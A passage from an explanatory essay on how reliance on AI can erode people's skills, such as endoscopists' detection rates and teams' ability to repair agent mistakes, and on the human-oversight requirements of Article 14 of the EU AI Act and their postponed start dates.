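Recent evidence from medicine supports this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part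 of the drop.

Coding agents may have a similar effect. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Restoring a system after a failure requires execution decisions. However, these figures don't measure whether people have become worse at making them.

Loss of skill also weakens the speed limit. A team that reopens 50 accounts a day is well practised. If a better agent makes only one mistake a month, each member of a team of six handles a repair about twice a year, and the team may no longer be able to reopen 50 accounts in a day. Managers can run a drill to find out. Grigorev's nightly restore proves that the backup works, but software carries it out, so nobody gets any practice.

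Practising a task by hand won't help where no team could do it manually, as with managing the hundreds of thousands of address records that AWS keeps for DynamoDB. The fallback there has to be simpler software or the last settings that worked, and people need to practise switching to it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The people in charge must be able to:

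- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

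An amendment has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes, including decisions about hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act covers fewer systems than its list of purposes suggests. A tool that only tidies a company's code would not normally count as high-risk. A benefits system that only carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt did, would probably not count as AI, because the Act's introduction excludes such programs from its definition of AI.

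Article 14 also sets no limit on speed and does not mention backups. It requires that an official be able to reverse a wrong decision about someone's benefits, but does not specify how many the official must be able to reverse in a day. If a system makes 500 mistakes a day and staff can reverse 50, regulators could reasonably argue that nobody is overseeing it "effectively". They will have to decide whether "effectively" covers staff numbers as well as design.
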